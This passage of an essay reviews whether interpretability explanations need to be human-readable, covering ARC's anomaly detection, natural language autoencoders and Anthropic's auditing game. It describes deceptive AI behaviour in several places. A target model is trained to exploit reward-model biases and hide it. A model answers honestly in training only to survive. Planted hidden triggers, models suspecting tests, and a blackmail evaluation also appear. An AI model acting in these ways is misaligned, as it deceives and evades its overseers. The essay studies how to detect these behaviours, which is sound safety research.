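Their point about rare cases is harder to answer. Much of a model's complexity deals with situations that no simple rule covers. These situations are often where the risks are, so a compressed explanation may leave out what a safety researcher most needs. They also quote Bob Rehder, a professor at New York University, who warns that explaining leads learners to look for general patterns and can make them overlook exceptions. If overseers behave the same way, they could be worse at noticing a rare failure with a short explanation than with none.

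Hendrycks and Hiscott therefore want researchers to put less effort into accounts of neurons and circuits, rather than to make those accounts shorter. They want researchers to study patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study the weather without tracing every molecule. They base part of their case on earlier work, such as a 2023 project in which DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of neurons involved in one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Those neurons performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

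### How much people can follow

Some papers give a numerical limit on how much people can follow without measuring it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) recommends sparsity as a measure of interpretability because people can handle only about five to nine items at once. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) proposes a smaller limit for simulatability, such as a linear regression with two variables or a decision tree with two levels of questions and four end points.

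The lower limit seems too strict. The label *"stop" after "don't" or "won't"* needs three levels when written as a tree that checks one word at a time, but most people understand it immediately. People also don't have to hold an explanation in memory if they can look at it while they work.

In experiments, people slow down gradually as explanations become more complex. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) reports an experiment in which people worked out the predictions of decision trees, logistic regressions (which add up weighted inputs) and neural networks. The more operations a model needed, the longer people took. Neural networks took noticeably longer than the other two, in some cases over 30 minutes, and the paper concludes that people can't simulate them when time is short.

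The same people spent much less time on a "what if" question about a single prediction, whichever type of model they had. They apparently didn't recalculate the whole model to answer it. How much complexity people can manage therefore depends on what they need to find out.

Lage and colleagues found that an extra line took people about one second and an extra concept about six. If those times stayed constant, 100 more lines would add less than two minutes and 100 more concepts would add ten. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates far beyond the short sets of rules they tested, and the real times might rise faster. Ten minutes would be acceptable for someone investigating a serious incident, but a team that reviewed 1,000 outputs a day would need another 167 hours of reading each day. The second premise is true, but the limit depends on how much time people have for each decision.

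Slower reading doesn't necessarily mean worse judgement. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a survey that measured correct answers instead of time. Some questions asked for the output of a formula, and others asked how the formula behaved when one variable changed within an interval. Many people could say that the output of 7x + log(y² + 3) rises with x, but few could calculate it in their heads. An overseer may only need to know how a change in the input affects the output, for example whether a model would have refused a request if it had come from a different user.

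Longer explanations might also make people more confident without making them more accurate, which would be worse than merely wasting their time. The evidence is indirect. Fürnkranz reported a weak preference for longer rules in some domains, but finding a rule plausible is different from relying on it. A direct test would give people short and long explanations, some of them false, and record both their answers and their confidence.

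There is better evidence that an explanation of any length can be convincing and wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) notes that several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon's brain scan, because the researchers had run many comparisons without correcting for chance. Long explanations carry a similar risk because each extra claim is another chance to fit by luck, like the exceptions added to the "stop" rule.

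### Explanations for algorithms

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) rejects the first premise. In its plan, an algorithm uses the explanation to detect when a model behaves as usual but for an unusual reason, so nobody has to read it. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates this with a model that predicts what cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model knows when its outputs may not reveal it.) The method has three steps:

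1. Collect cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is in the vault.
2. Find an explanation of why the model predicts that image in those cases.
3. In each new case, test whether the explanation still accounts for the prediction, and raise an alarm if it doesn't.

Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The image normally stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms, but now it stays the same because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. The algorithm should raise an alarm because the reason has changed, even though the prediction looks normal.

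ARC hopes the method would also catch a model that answers honestly during training only in order to survive, but lies once it is in use. The same parts of the model might produce both kinds of answer, but its honest answers would vary with its beliefs, while its lies would vary with its strategy.

In ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, Paul Christiano gives several reasons for not requiring that people understand the explanation. Finding a readable explanation is probably much harder than finding any explanation. With a formal definition of "explanation", a computer could also score candidates and search for better ones.

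Christiano first considers the hope that an explanation needs no more parameters than the model it explains. For GPT-3, that would allow up to 175 billion parameters. A computer might be able to build the explanation step by step while training the model.

Christiano then gives a counterexample from the Game of Life, whose rules might take 200 bits to write down. A regularity in the game could depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells, so explaining it would take more bits than the rules do. But such a pattern can cause a regularity only if it appears often, so a search that uses as much computing power as the simulation should be able to find it.

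Christiano also argues that if nobody could find explanations specific enough to separate real safety from tampered sensors, it might also be impossible to train a system to tell the two apart, even with perfectly labelled examples. He concedes that there is no simple argument that finding explanations is feasible, and calls this step the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk. When he wrote the post, ARC had neither a strong argument that the search would work in the worst case nor a convincing counterexample.

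If the method worked, it would show that an explanation can help with oversight even if humans can't read it. Researchers could also test the method without reading any explanations. ARC suggests training a model with a hidden trigger and checking whether the algorithm flags inputs that contain it. In a convincing test, the defenders would commit to their algorithm before an attacker chose how to plant the trigger.

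People would still have to decide which training cases were normal and what to do after an alarm. ARC suggests shutting the model down and retraining it on the flagged case. It acknowledges that this might not be enough if the shutdown were dangerous or if people couldn't judge the flagged case.

False alarms could also create a need for readable explanations. Suppose a system produces a million outputs a day and the algorithm wrongly flags one in 1,000. Reviewing those 1,000 alarms at five minutes each would take 83 hours, and reviewers would want a short account of what set off each one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring that can trigger either automated safeguards or human review. Human reviewers will often need a readable explanation, unlike automated safeguards.

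### AI agents as readers

Another reply to the argument is that AI agents could read long explanations and report to people. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) already produce more text than people can read. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, an NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and applying it to every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. The explanations for a transcript of that length would total five million tokens and take 250 hours to read, assuming three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute.

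Anthropic tested an AI reader, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, in an auditing game. The agent had to find the motive behind a target model's odd habits. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to seek high scores from its reward model, the system that rates a model's answers during training. The training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Anthropic then trained the target to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

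Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when it had an NLA but no access to the training data. Without an NLA, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful attempt, the auditor got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, then found that the NLA's text for the response mentioned known biases of reward models.

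This is at least a fourfold improvement, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. Running it repeatedly would help only up to a point. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 75% chance of producing at least one correct report. But someone would have to identify that report without knowing the answer, and because the attempts would use the same NLA and auditor, their failures would probably be correlated.

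The result also depended on which layer the researchers chose. They trained the NLA on a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases but not the general motive. In a real audit, nobody would know in advance which layer to use. The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the auditor found, and it was almost a distraction when the auditor could search the documents about the invented study directly.

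AI readers also helped measure how often Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took NLA explanations at 50 random tokens from each transcript, and an AI grader checked whether any of them showed such a suspicion. The grader found it in 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The model rarely or never stated this suspicion in the tests. The rates tended to fall when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic, as they should if the NLA was picking up real suspicion.

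On a test that tempted the model to commit blackmail, however, the grader found fewer suspicions than the model had openly stated. Each statement was a small part of a response of several thousand tokens, so the random sample often missed it. If the relevant passage made up 1% of a response, 50 random tokens would miss it 60% of the time. A larger sample might not have helped, because even the explanations for neighbouring tokens didn't mention the suspicion.

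### False details and the question of who checks the reader

NLAs often invent details. Given a text about Korean historical records, one NLA named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract claims about the input from NLA explanations and check them against the text. Claims were true more often when they were about broad themes rather than details, and when they recurred across neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

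The researchers therefore read NLA explanations for themes and put more weight on repeated claims. This approach may work less well for claims about the model's reasoning, which nobody can check against the input. Repetition is also weaker evidence when errors have a common cause. An NLA that draws a wrong conclusion from one activation could easily draw the same conclusion from similar ones.

False details make the extra length of an explanation less useful, even to a reader with time to read it all. If only the themes are reliable, a 500-token explanation may contain only a sentence or two that an overseer can use. An AI agent can read the rest quickly but still can't rely on it.

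Other evidence can help settle what a passage means. In one test, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and also referred to deception. Because those references appeared only when the model gave its answer, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy and hadn't planned to deceive anyone. A separate method, which traces how SAE features influence an output, confirmed that the model had calculated 491 in advance. An AI reader that only counted mentions of deception might have reported that the model was lying.

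People can check an AI reader on a sample of its work. For the measure of suspicion, two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand, and the AI grader agreed with them on 97%. The check in the auditing game was weaker, because two researchers graded 22 reports and then adjusted the grader's instructions until it matched their judgements. Its agreement on those reports doesn't show how accurate it was on others. The target, the auditor and the grader were all Claude models, so they could miss the same problems.

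An agent's choices are easier to check when they lead to a measurable result. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, had a Claude agent or a simple search choose neurons using their automated descriptions and other evidence, then used those neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. People can measure how much harmful text a neuron catches without reading the descriptions or trusting the agent's reasons for choosing it.

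Researchers can check auditors in a similar way by planting problems, because they then know the right answer. This tests whether an auditor can find the kinds of problem that researchers thought to plant. An auditor could pass every test and still miss an unfamiliar problem, or hide one if it had a motive to.

### Summaries and detail on request

A third reply is that people can read only a little, so they should be given the right part. An overseer could start with a summary and ask for more detail where it seemed necessary. But apart from the problem of choosing what matters, shortening an explanation loses information. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut NLA explanations to two or three sentences, reconstruction of the activations became substantially worse.

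*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes an AI assistant that answers questions about another model, such as when that model deliberately underperforms. Steinhardt's organisation, Transluce, plans to train the assistant on a large collection of experiments on that model. The assistant would turn each question into a criterion that people could test, then produce data that meets it. An overseer could examine a few examples without reading a full explanation. This was a research plan when Transluce published it in July 2026, and the idea still needs testing.

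Asking an NLA questions about activations can introduce new errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs to answer such questions and found that simply rewording the questions changed test scores by up to ten percentage points in either direction. A question can also suggest a false answer. When asked about a model's response on bypassing electronic locks, one system gave a false account about choosing a memorable brand name. The researchers found such errors harder to recognise than those in ordinary NLA text, which is not prompted by a question.

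An overseer also has to know what to ask. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA explanations suggested that the model had decided the user was a native Russian speaker well before it replied. The researchers therefore suspected that some training prompts had been translated into English but their responses had not, and they found data of this kind. They say it is hard to imagine what question would have led them to the same observation.

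In that case, incomplete and partly false explanations helped people find a cause they could correct. The researchers didn't need to trust the NLA, because the training data confirmed their suspicion. This suggests using unprompted explanations to find questions, then answering them in detail with a method that can be asked questions. This approach would help less with a problem that left no trace outside the model.

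### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on explaining neural networks fully by dividing them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced that the team now concentrates on work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text has been easier.

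Lindsey also gives reasons that have little to do with explanation length. Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so Anthropic needs ways to monitor activations directly. The company also has to investigate incidents in which its models behaved badly and explain the causes clearly to the public.

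The update is evidence that this team currently finds partial, readable explanations more useful than pursuing complete ones. It is much weaker evidence that a complete explanation would be too complex to help, because the team never had one for a large model to try, and being hard to find doesn't make an explanation hard to read.

Lindsey's reasons also differ in whether they require people to read explanations. Public accounts of an incident have to be readable, but monitoring may require people to read only the cases that a monitor flags. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, although Lindsey says these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

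Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems and measuring progress on them. Two leading teams have now given complete explanations lower priority, but both are choosing how to spend limited time, and a method unlikely to succeed soon could still be valuable later.

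Some researchers have become more optimistic about complete explanations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the image network InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata reports that 99% to 100% of them are in a version with a modified architecture but the same size and training data.

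If the hypothesis is right, compressing each neuron's behaviour into a readable label may be less of a problem than Hendrycks and Hiscott fear. The full set of labels would still be too long to read, and answering many questions about the network would also require describing how the neurons work together.
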